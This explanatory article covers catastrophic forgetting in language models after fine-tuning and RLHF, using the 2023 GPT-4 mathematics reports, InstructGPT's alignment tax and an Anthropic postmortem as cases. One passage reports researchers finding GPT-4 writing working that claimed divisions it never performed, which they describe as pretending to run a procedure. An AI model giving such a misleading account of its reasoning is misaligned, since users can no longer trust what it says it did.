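# Catastrophic forgetting in language models after fine-tuning and updates: the training data or RLHF itself?

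## What forgetting is and how language models are updated

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a neural network learns something new. Researchers first described it around 1990 in small networks that learned simple sums and patterns, and it now affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train these models to predict general text, then train them further in several rounds to follow instructions, suit people's preferences or solve problems in a chosen field. A round that improves one of these things can make the model worse at something it did well before, most famously mathematics. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the round in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, but the older research gives reason to expect some loss from almost any further training.

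### From small networks to deep ones

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts every weight to reduce the network's error on examples. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a network addition this way. The network first trained on the 17 single-digit sums in which one of the numbers is 1, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 sums containing a 2. Within five trials, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero.

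People forget too, but more slowly. Barnes and Underwood showed this in 1959 with volunteers who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task modelled on that experiment, the loss was again abrupt, and Ratcliff found the same in 1990 with networks of several types and sizes. All three researchers attributed the loss to the single set of weights that all the examples share. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one example to similar ones, but it also means that new training can disrupt anything the network has already learned.

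French reviews some findings from the following decade that bear directly on language models. Mixing old items in with the new ones, then called rehearsal and now usually replay, reduced forgetting in every variant that researchers tried. Robins showed in 1995 that the original items were not necessary. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these made-up pairs into the new training, which worked somewhat less well but was still useful. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it had apparently lost. It often relearned very quickly, so the weights of those networks must have kept traces of the old learning, although later work found deeper losses.

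McRae and Hetherington (1993) reported that interference disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a domain with a lot of regular structure. The general text used in a language model's initial training resembles such a sample, but training on it gives only partial protection against forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites evidence that larger models and more initial training data make networks more robust, but still describes forgetting as a persistent obstacle.

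*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gave the modern explanation of the mechanism, which is that training on a task B changes weights that matter for an earlier task A. The team, mostly at DeepMind, made several tasks from a standard set of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels of every image, using a different fixed rule for each task. The tasks were equally hard but required different solutions. The error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training switched to the second. Holding every weight equally close to its old value protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation, a penalty that mainly restricts changes to the weights the old task depends on, solved this problem. With it, one network of fixed size could retain a whole series of tasks, so the network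 must already have had room for them.

### Two tasks and two weights

Even a model with only two weights can reproduce the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and earlier training has set the weights (w₁, w₂) to (1, 0). Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), which the model gives. Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1), but the model gives 1.

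Now train on B alone. The squared error is (w₁ + w₂)², and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error. Since both numbers in B's input equal 1, both weights have the same effect, and both fall by the same amount at every step. With a step size of 0.1 the first steps look like this:

| Steps on B | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
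|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.68, −0.32) | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.608, −0.392) | 0.608 | 0.216 |
| limit | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Training ends at (0.5, −0.5), which solves B but halves the output on A. The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Gradient descent does not reach them because the error on B is zero for any two weights that add up to zero, so B's data does not distinguish (1, −1) from (0.5, −0.5). The procedure stops at the first solution on its path, which is also the one nearest to the starting point, about 0.71 away compared with 1 for (1, −1).

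Training on A's data again gradually reverses the forgetting. Another round on A restores w₁ to 1, and the next round on B ends at (0.75, −0.75), where the output on A is 0.75. After one more round on each, that output is 0.875. The remaining error halves with each pair of rounds, and the weights approach (1, −1). Forgetting also disappears if the inputs do not overlap. If B has the input (0, 1) and the target −1, only w₂ affects its output, so training on B doesn't change w₁ and the output on A stays at 1.

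So forgetting happens in this model only when both tasks use the same weights and A's data is absent while B trains. It can happen even though the model has enough capacity, since two weights are enough for both tasks.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out the general case for linear models in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. When the new task is a single example with input x and target y, training to convergence moves the weights from w to w + x(y − w·x)/‖x‖². With the numbers above, this gives (1, 0) − (1, 1)/2, which is (0.5, −0.5) again. They proved that the second task leaves the first intact for all targets if and only if the inputs of the two tasks lie at angles of 0 or 90 degrees to each other. After one pass through both tasks, the worst possible forgetting at an angle θ is ½cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), which peaks at 45 degrees, the angle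 between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Partial overlap is therefore worse than either full overlap or none. A language model's tasks plausibly overlap in part, since a conversation about cooking and an algebra problem share a language but differ in most other ways, though no single angle measures the overlap in a deep network.

The proof assumes that a single set of weights can solve every task. If the new training requires a different answer to the same input, no weights can produce both, and the model must lose the old answer. This would happen if a model that used to write out its working were trained to reply in one line. Although a shortage of parameters doesn't cause forgetting, adding more can reduce it, as *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) shows for a linear model with two tasks.

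### The stages of an update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. All later training is called post-training, and the reference model is the model as it was before the stage being discussed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic sequence of post-training stages, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

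Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and trains the model to reproduce example answers. It raises the probability of each token in the example answer, however unlikely the model was to write that answer itself. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the model went through an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts 16 times.

The next stage trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, on human comparisons. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Training then adjusts the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The reward model is a separate network, so this stage doesn't change the language model and cannot by itself cause forgetting.

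In the RLHF stage, the model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers sampled from the current model are called on-policy data. Ouyang and colleagues also reduce the reward at each token by a penalty that grows as the model departs from the SFT model. They added it to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality stops improving.

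The penalty rests on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over answers lies from another. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the updated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. For each answer, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the two results using the new probabilities:

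0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The KL divergence would be zero if training had changed nothing. A coefficient β sets how much reward the model loses for moving away from the reference model. If β were 0.1, an answer whose probability had risen from 0.5 to 0.9 would lose about 0.06 points of reward. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the reference model's probabilities instead of the updated model's gives 0.51 for the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues average over the updated model's answers, while Shenfeld and colleagues average over the base model's, so KL figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

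Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The drop shrank greatly when they mixed pretraining text into the RLHF updates. They called it an alignment tax, a term for the fall in general capability that accompanies training on human preferences. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) classify the alignment tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

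Many developers now replace the reward model and the RLHF stage with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. As Kim and colleagues set it out, the method compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model and widens the margin

m = ln(new/old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new/old probability of the rejected answer).

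The loss is −ln σ(βm), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, m is about 1.39. But m also grows when both answers become less likely, if the rejected one falls further. The coefficient β again limits the distance from the reference model. DPO usually trains on a fixed collection of pairs, so its data are not on-policy. This makes it a useful comparison for RLHF, which also uses human preferences but has the model write new answers for a reward model to score.

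The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Shenfeld and colleagues used this method to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics questions. The reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no explicit KL penalty. For each question, the training compared the model's answers with one another and made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The order of the stages varies between models. Some developers train a pretrained model on reasoning problems straight away, and others start with a model that already follows instructions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examines examples of both.

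### Measuring what an update has cost

To put a number on the loss, Kim and colleagues run the reference model and the updated model on the same set of benchmarks, standard tests with scores from 0 to 1. The forgetting score is the reference model's mean score minus the updated model's:

F = C(reference) − C(updated), where C is the mean over all the benchmarks.

A positive F means the update made the model worse on average. A fall from 0.62 to 0.58 gives an F of 0.04.

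The score is convenient, but it can be zero even when a great deal has changed. If a model gains ten points on a coding test and loses ten on a mathematics test, the mean stays the same and does not show the loss in mathematics. Gains can also offset losses within a single benchmark. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update. If 12 of its right answers have become wrong and 12 wrong ones have become right, the forgetting score is zero, although the model has lost a fifth of what it used to get right.

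Some of those 12 changes may be luck, because a model that does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes guess correctly and then guess differently the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of right-to-wrong changes due to guessing as (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b), where a and b are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy of 60% both times, the formula gives 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5 questions in 100. That leaves roughly 7 of the 12 changes unexplained by guessing. The estimate relies on the simplifying assumptions that a model without the answer is equally likely to pick any option and that its guesses before and after are independent.

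Even a corrected count measures only the model's behaviour, which is what it does under the prompt in the test. Its capability, which is what it can do under some suitable prompt, may be greater. Harmon and colleagues saw this difference in models specialised for programming. Such a model might answer a question about an American president and then continue with lines of code, sometimes with the answer inside them, so the scoring program had trouble finding it. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A low score in such cases partly reflects a change in how the model responds, and the knowledge may be intact.

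A single update changes the data a model is trained on, its training objective, and its distance from the reference model, so any of the three could cause the loss. On the data view, abilities decline because the feedback data contain too little that exercises them, as when a model trains on task B without examples of task A. On the reward view, optimising a narrow score degrades qualities that the score does not measure. On the distance view, any training weakens old abilities in proportion to how far it moves the model from its starting point, whatever the data or the reward. On the hidden-ability view, much of the apparent loss is a change in behaviour, and the right prompt or a little retraining would bring the ability back.

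## The reported fall in GPT-4's mathematics in 2023 and what it can show

The best-known report of such a loss dates from 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March and an updated version in June, and many users were complaining that the model had become worse. In July, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers had collapsed, which seemed to confirm the complaints.

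The three researchers worked at Stanford and Berkeley. OpenAI let programmers use dated copies of its models, called snapshots, so the team could ask the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. They did the same with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They kept the randomness of the answers low and used OpenAI's default settings for background instructions.

### Primes and composites

In its first version, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* tested mathematics with 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?". GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes and 0% by always answering no. For the revised version, the researchers added 500 composite numbers (numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves), drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On the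 combined 1,000 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The revised results also show how the June snapshot reached its score. It correctly called 499 of the 500 composite numbers composite, but also gave that answer for 488 of the 500 primes. It therefore got only 12 primes right, or 2.4%, as in the first version. If the March figure for primes also carries over from the first version, the March snapshot got 488 primes right and therefore 352 composites, about 70%. It would then have answered "prime" for 98% of the primes but only 30% of the composites, whereas the June snapshot answered "composite" almost regardless of the number.

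### Answers without working

The prompt included an instruction to think step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This can help because the model can use any intermediate results it writes down when it produces the answer. In March GPT-4 followed the instruction. For 17077, it checked whether the number was even, found the square root, listed the primes below the root and concluded that none of them divided 17077. In June it replied only "No". The average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9.

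A second test asked the models to count the happy numbers in an interval of six to ten whole numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 such questions fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average length of its answers fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10. Most of the June answers gave the count as one. Since about one number in seven is happy, an interval of this size contains roughly one on average, and a model that always answered "one" would often be right.

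Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated both tests without the request to think step by step:

| Model and test | March, without | March, with | June, without | June, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes and composites | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, primes and composites | 50.5% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 32.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

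Asking GPT-4 to show its working raised the March snapshot's accuracy by 24.4 points on primes and 56.6 points on happy numbers, but raised the June snapshot's by 0.1 and 3.2 points. Without that request, the two snapshots were much closer, with the June one 8.6 points worse on primes and 5 points better on happy numbers. Most of the reported fall therefore coincided with GPT-4 no longer writing out its working.

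GPT-3.5 improved over the same period. In March it tended to write "No" before working through the problem, so it sometimes answered wrongly even though its working reached the right conclusion. In June it put the working first. Its accuracy on primes and composites rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and on happy numbers from 30.6% to 48.2%. Explaining GPT-4's fall by fine-tuning in general also requires explaining these gains.

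The researchers suspected that a weaker tendency to follow instructions was a common factor in GPT-4's changes. In a separate test they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of answers that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June snapshot still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which few people would call a lost ability. On a medical licensing exam, the score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, although 12.2% of the answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because many of the March answers were in a format that the surrounding software could not read.

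### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, responded to the first version of the study before the revision came out. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that the study had measured a change in behaviour but had given no evidence of a change in capability. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities during pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. The fine-tuning that follows is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress those capabilities. They therefore expected a model's behaviour to vary a good deal between updates while its capabilities stayed largely the same.

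To support this, they asked the same four snapshots about 500 composite numbers, since the original questions contained only primes. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and mostly guessed, each with a default answer. Fine-tuning might have set the default by accident, for instance if one version was trained on more questions about primes and another on more questions about composites.

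Narayanan and Kapoor also read GPT-4's written working and found that it often left out the calculation. In one of the March answers, GPT-4 listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor of 19997, then stated that none of them divided it, without doing any division. They described this as pretending to run the procedure. They admitted that the boundary between pretending and reasoning was unclear, but said that writing out the remainder for each divisor would be clear evidence of reasoning.

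Some of the March answers come close to that standard. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked about 19997 a second time, GPT-4 wrote out the result of dividing it by each candidate divisor, such as 425.47 for 47. In another answer it tried to divide 4323 by 3, wrote "1441 with a remainder" and called the number prime, although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. That is a failed calculation and hard to describe as a guess. The evidence on this point is thin, however, because the researchers inspected only eight numbers by hand.

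The objection about code is easier to settle. In the first version of the study, a program counted as correct only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 had written it, and by that measure GPT-4 fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June snapshot had added text around the code, mainly the marks that make a chat window display it as code. For the revised version, the researchers removed this text and ran the programs again. GPT-4 had in fact become better at solving the problems, with 52% of its programs passing the tests in March and 70% in June.

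### What the two sets of composites can show

The two teams disagree about GPT-4's mathematics partly because they tested it on very different composite numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of these are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they are composite. To rule out such shortcuts, Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, both above 30. About 5% of the composites in the range (906) meet this condition, so a random sample of 500 composites from the full range would contain about 27 of them.

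A model that looked only at the last digit, answering "composite" if the number was even or ended in 5 and "prime" otherwise, would get every prime right and about 67% of the randomly drawn composites. Its overall score would be about 84%, and GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March. The published answers also fit this rule. Three of the eight numbers that Chen, Zaharia and Zou inspected were composite. GPT-4 correctly identified 16450 and 9175 but missed 4323, which cannot be recognised as composite by its last digit. The match does not prove that GPT-4 used the rule, since a model that tried every divisor and made many mistakes could get the same score. But it makes 84% on this set weak evidence that GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime.

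The last-digit model would score zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, as would a model that always answers "prime" or one that correctly checks every divisor up to 29 and then stops. Their test therefore shows that the March snapshot rarely completed the procedure. It can't show that GPT-4 was unable to detect divisors, and it got about 70% of the random composites right, which suggests that it could detect the easy ones. "Equally bad" fairly describes the four snapshots on hard composites, but not on ordinary ones.

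The happy-number questions are better evidence that something useful had disappeared. They first appeared in the study's revision, so the reply does not address them. A model can't score 83.6% on them by always giving the same answer, and the March snapshot scored only 27.0% when the prompt did not ask for the working. To reach 83.6% with the working, it must have done a lot of correct arithmetic. The June snapshot did not do so under either prompt.

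Neither team tested whether the model could still have done so. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June snapshot skipped the working even when the prompt asked for it, but they did not look for a prompt that would bring the working back. Other researchers have since recovered hidden abilities from models whose weights they could examine and retrain. The results for GPT-4 in June 2023 establish a large change in behaviour on two kinds of mathematical question, but not whether the underlying capability was damaged.

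### Why outsiders cannot name the cause

A researcher would have to know what the update consisted of to connect the change with RLHF, the feedback data or any other part of the update, and OpenAI did not disclose this. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a spokesperson declined to comment on the study, and the magazine noted that the company was unwilling to discuss how it trains its models. In a blog post of 20 July 2023, OpenAI said that most of its measures had improved but acknowledged that performance on some tasks might have become worse, without giving a cause.

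People outside OpenAI offered several guesses about the cause. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University suggested to Scientific American that the company might have trained GPT-4 to avoid offensive or dangerous answers and shortened its answers about primes as a side effect. In the same study, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5% between March and June, which gives her suggestion some support. She also thought that poor new training data might have made its mathematical answers less detailed. Kapoor proposed that the fine-tuning data had contained fewer primes and more composites after March. On the website Hugging Face, one reader of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* wondered whether RLHF had caused the decline because the human feedback was sometimes wrong. Another reader thought that training GPT-4 to call outside programs and to pay more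 attention to developers' standing instructions had probably mattered more.

Each of these guesses predicts shorter answers or a new default answer, so the published results don't show which is right. Outsiders could not examine the weights or retrain the March version while varying the data, the objective and the distance one at a time. They also did not know whether OpenAI had made the June version by training the March version further or by fine-tuning the same pretrained model afresh. If it was fine-tuned afresh, the June model would never have had the March model's habits, so its short answers would not be forgetting.

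James Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. He compared fine-tuning to gene editing, in which a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. The comparison describes the risk well, but it applies to any further training, not just training on human feedback.

### Harsher judges

Users' complaints are weaker evidence than the test results, because people can become dissatisfied with a model that has not changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this effect in the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". They selected 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. These versions included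 the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Visitors' preferences between the two models hardly moved. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. That share should have shifted if some models had deteriorated while others had not.

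New visitors and harder questions could also have produced the rise, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked for both. They followed individual voters, identified in the records by a code based on their network address, and found that the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were already harsher on their first recorded vote. On easy English questions with a single reply, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. The records do not include the text of the questions, so these checks may have missed some change in difficulty. The records also cannot show whether voters raised their standards or became better at noticing mistakes.

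Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes, 17 would have appeared to be getting significantly worse, most likely because people got used to better models and judged the old ones against them. A rise in complaints is therefore a poor sign of forgetting. How much this change in users' standards contributed to the complaints of mid-2023 is uncertain, because only about 105,000 of the votes date from that year, and GPT-4 then had few better rivals. The change does not affect the prime and happy-number results, since a program can check those answers against the correct ones.

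### Faults outside the model

Answers can also get worse when the software around a model changes, even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic described such a case in April 2026, after a month of investigating complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved retraining.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long delays had made the program appear to freeze. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A programming error made the deletion repeat at every later turn in that session. The model kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repetitive.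 Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April to the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's request, to make a wordy new model more concise. It limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two different models. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The drop is small compared with GPT-4's in 2023, but it shows that asking for shorter answers can lower performance without any further training.

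The word "forgetful" suits the deletion error, but the abilities stored in the weights were unaffected, and repairing the software restored the old behaviour. This was hard to see from outside the company. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing straight away. Many of the symptoms she described match Anthropic's account. She could show from her records that the behaviour had changed, but only Anthropic could explain why, and outsiders cannot independently check its explanation.

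Tests like those of Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who sent questions to fixed snapshots through OpenAI's API, would have helped in this case. Anthropic says the three changes did not affect its own API, so the same questions sent to the same Claude model that way would have shown no decline. That would have pointed to the surrounding software.

This check can fail, because faults can affect the programming interface too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server errors that degraded answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of the requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Faults like these come and go, and they leave most answers intact. GPT-4's change in June 2023 was far more uniform. It called nearly every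 number "composite", nearly every answer was a single word, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the same lack of working when they ran the questions themselves. A passing server fault is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a lasting change to the model, or to the way OpenAI ran it, is much more likely.

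## The view that the loss comes from what the feedback data leaves out

OpenAI has not said what went into the June 2023 update of GPT-4, but in 2022 it described InstructGPT's training data in detail. That description is the main evidence for the data view, according to which further training preserves the abilities its prompts exercise, while the others decay.

### Why an unexercised ability should decay

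Training changes a model's weights only to improve its answers to the prompts in the current data. If none of those prompts involves algebra, training won't correct the model's algebra, however bad it becomes. The conversation data alone determine how the weights shared by algebra and conversation change. This is why task A lost half its output in the two-weight model described earlier. On the data view, a model trained on perfect human ratings of poems and emails would still lose some of its mathematics, and adding enough mathematics to the rated data would prevent the loss.

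*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) puts the argument in mathematical form. It treats a model as a mixture of two kinds of output, old and new, and follows the share s of the probability that goes to the old kind. Suppose for simplicity that the two kinds do not overlap. The probability of a new example is then proportional to 1 − s, so supervised training on new examples alone maximises ln(1 − s), which is highest when s is zero. The old kind disappears completely, even if the model began by producing it perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training examples are old ones, training instead maximises

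λ ln s + (1 − λ) ln(1 − s).

The derivative, λ/s − (1 − λ)/(1 − s), is zero when s = λ, so if 10% of the examples in the data are old, the old kind keeps 10% of the probability.

This is the purest form of the data view, but it applies only loosely to a language model. In the theory, the two kinds of output compete for one fixed total of probability, whereas a language model has a separate total for each prompt. Training on recipes therefore makes proofs less likely only if it also changes what the model writes when someone asks for a proof. The result also concerns supervised training. In reinforcement learning, according to the same paper, old examples mainly prevent a run of batches without any, which would act like training on new data alone.

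Recent experiments with reinforcement learning show the expected loss. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that training on one domain and then on another, such as mathematics and chat, typically lowers the score on the first. The second stage has no prompts from the first domain and, because the reference model is reset between stages, no penalty for moving away from the original model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how its developers order the training stages to limit forgetting, and then recover test scores that the more specialised stages may have lowered.

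### What InstructGPT's prompts covered

Most of InstructGPT's feedback prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. Contractors sorted the reward model's prompts into ten categories:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, advertisements, emails) | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
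| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions with the facts or options supplied | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

The prompts for the RLHF stage had a similar distribution. Mathematics and translation both occurred but had no categories of their own. Among the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues modelled on real ones, a request for the derivative of the sine function appears under open questions, and a request for a translation into Spanish appears under rewriting. At least 96% of the data was in English.

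The team then ran the models on public tests. SQuAD asks questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph does not answer. DROP asks questions that require reasoning about the details of a passage, for example which of several age groups is the second largest. It comes closest to mathematics, since the team ran no mathematics test as such. For both, the score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. The translation score measures overlap with a human translation, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short description. The largest models, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

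| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
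| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 20.6 points lower on SQuAD and 14.8 lower on translation after RLHF, and its score on DROP halved. It improved at some skills that the feedback did exercise. Its score for summarising news articles rose from 0.196 to 0.227, and its accuracy at judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage, a form of classification, rose from 56.3% to 70.4%. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the loss came from what the feedback data leaves out.

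A comparison in the other direction also fits this view. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. When contractors compared answers to customers' prompts, they preferred InstructGPT's to those of the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to such collections favouring classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Both models still did better than plain GPT-3, so the comparison shows that data limit what a model gains but doesn't show that missing data make it forget.

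### Mixing pretraining text back in

To reverse the losses, the team added a third term to the quantity that the RLHF stage maximises. They called the resulting method PPO-ptx, and InstructGPT is the name of the models it produced. In slightly simplified notation, training maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z).

The first average is over feedback prompts x and the answers y that the current model, π, writes. r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The next term is the KL penalty described earlier, with the supervised model π₀ as the reference and β set to 0.02. The last term averages over passages z from GPT-3's original training data, not feedback, and rewards the model for continuing to assign them high probability. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

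The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. A full run of 256,000 answers used about two million passages. The amount of text mattered as well as its weight in the formula. With four passages per answer and the same γ, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on.

The extra term reversed most of the losses. With worked examples in the prompt, it recovered all of the lost performance on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without them, it recovered 78% on SQuAD and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. HellaSwag scores ended above GPT-3's with or without examples. The reward on unseen prompts fell only slightly, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

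Ouyang and colleagues also tried to prevent the losses with a stronger KL penalty and no pretraining text. On their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion weights, they raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value, and used GPT-3 itself as the reference model. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP still never fully recovered.

This comparison is the study's best evidence for the data view. Both methods hold the model near an earlier state, but they use different text. The KL penalty is computed on answers to feedback prompts, so it can register a change in how the model writes an advertisement but gives no direct signal about how it handles a French sentence. The pretraining term covers text of every kind. The comparison is imperfect because the RLHF stage started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so some of the loss may have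 occurred before either method was applied.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

Adding old text takes a lot of resources, so Kim and colleagues looked for a less demanding remedy in the preference data. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair of preferred and rejected answers a three-part risk score and trains only on the pairs with the lowest scores.

The first is the reference margin, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, both under the reference model. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference for the rejected answer. Kim and colleagues treat both as risky, but for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they weight positive margins by 0.75 and negative ones by 0.25, so a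 margin of 0.4 adds 0.30 to the risk and a margin of −0.4 adds 0.10.

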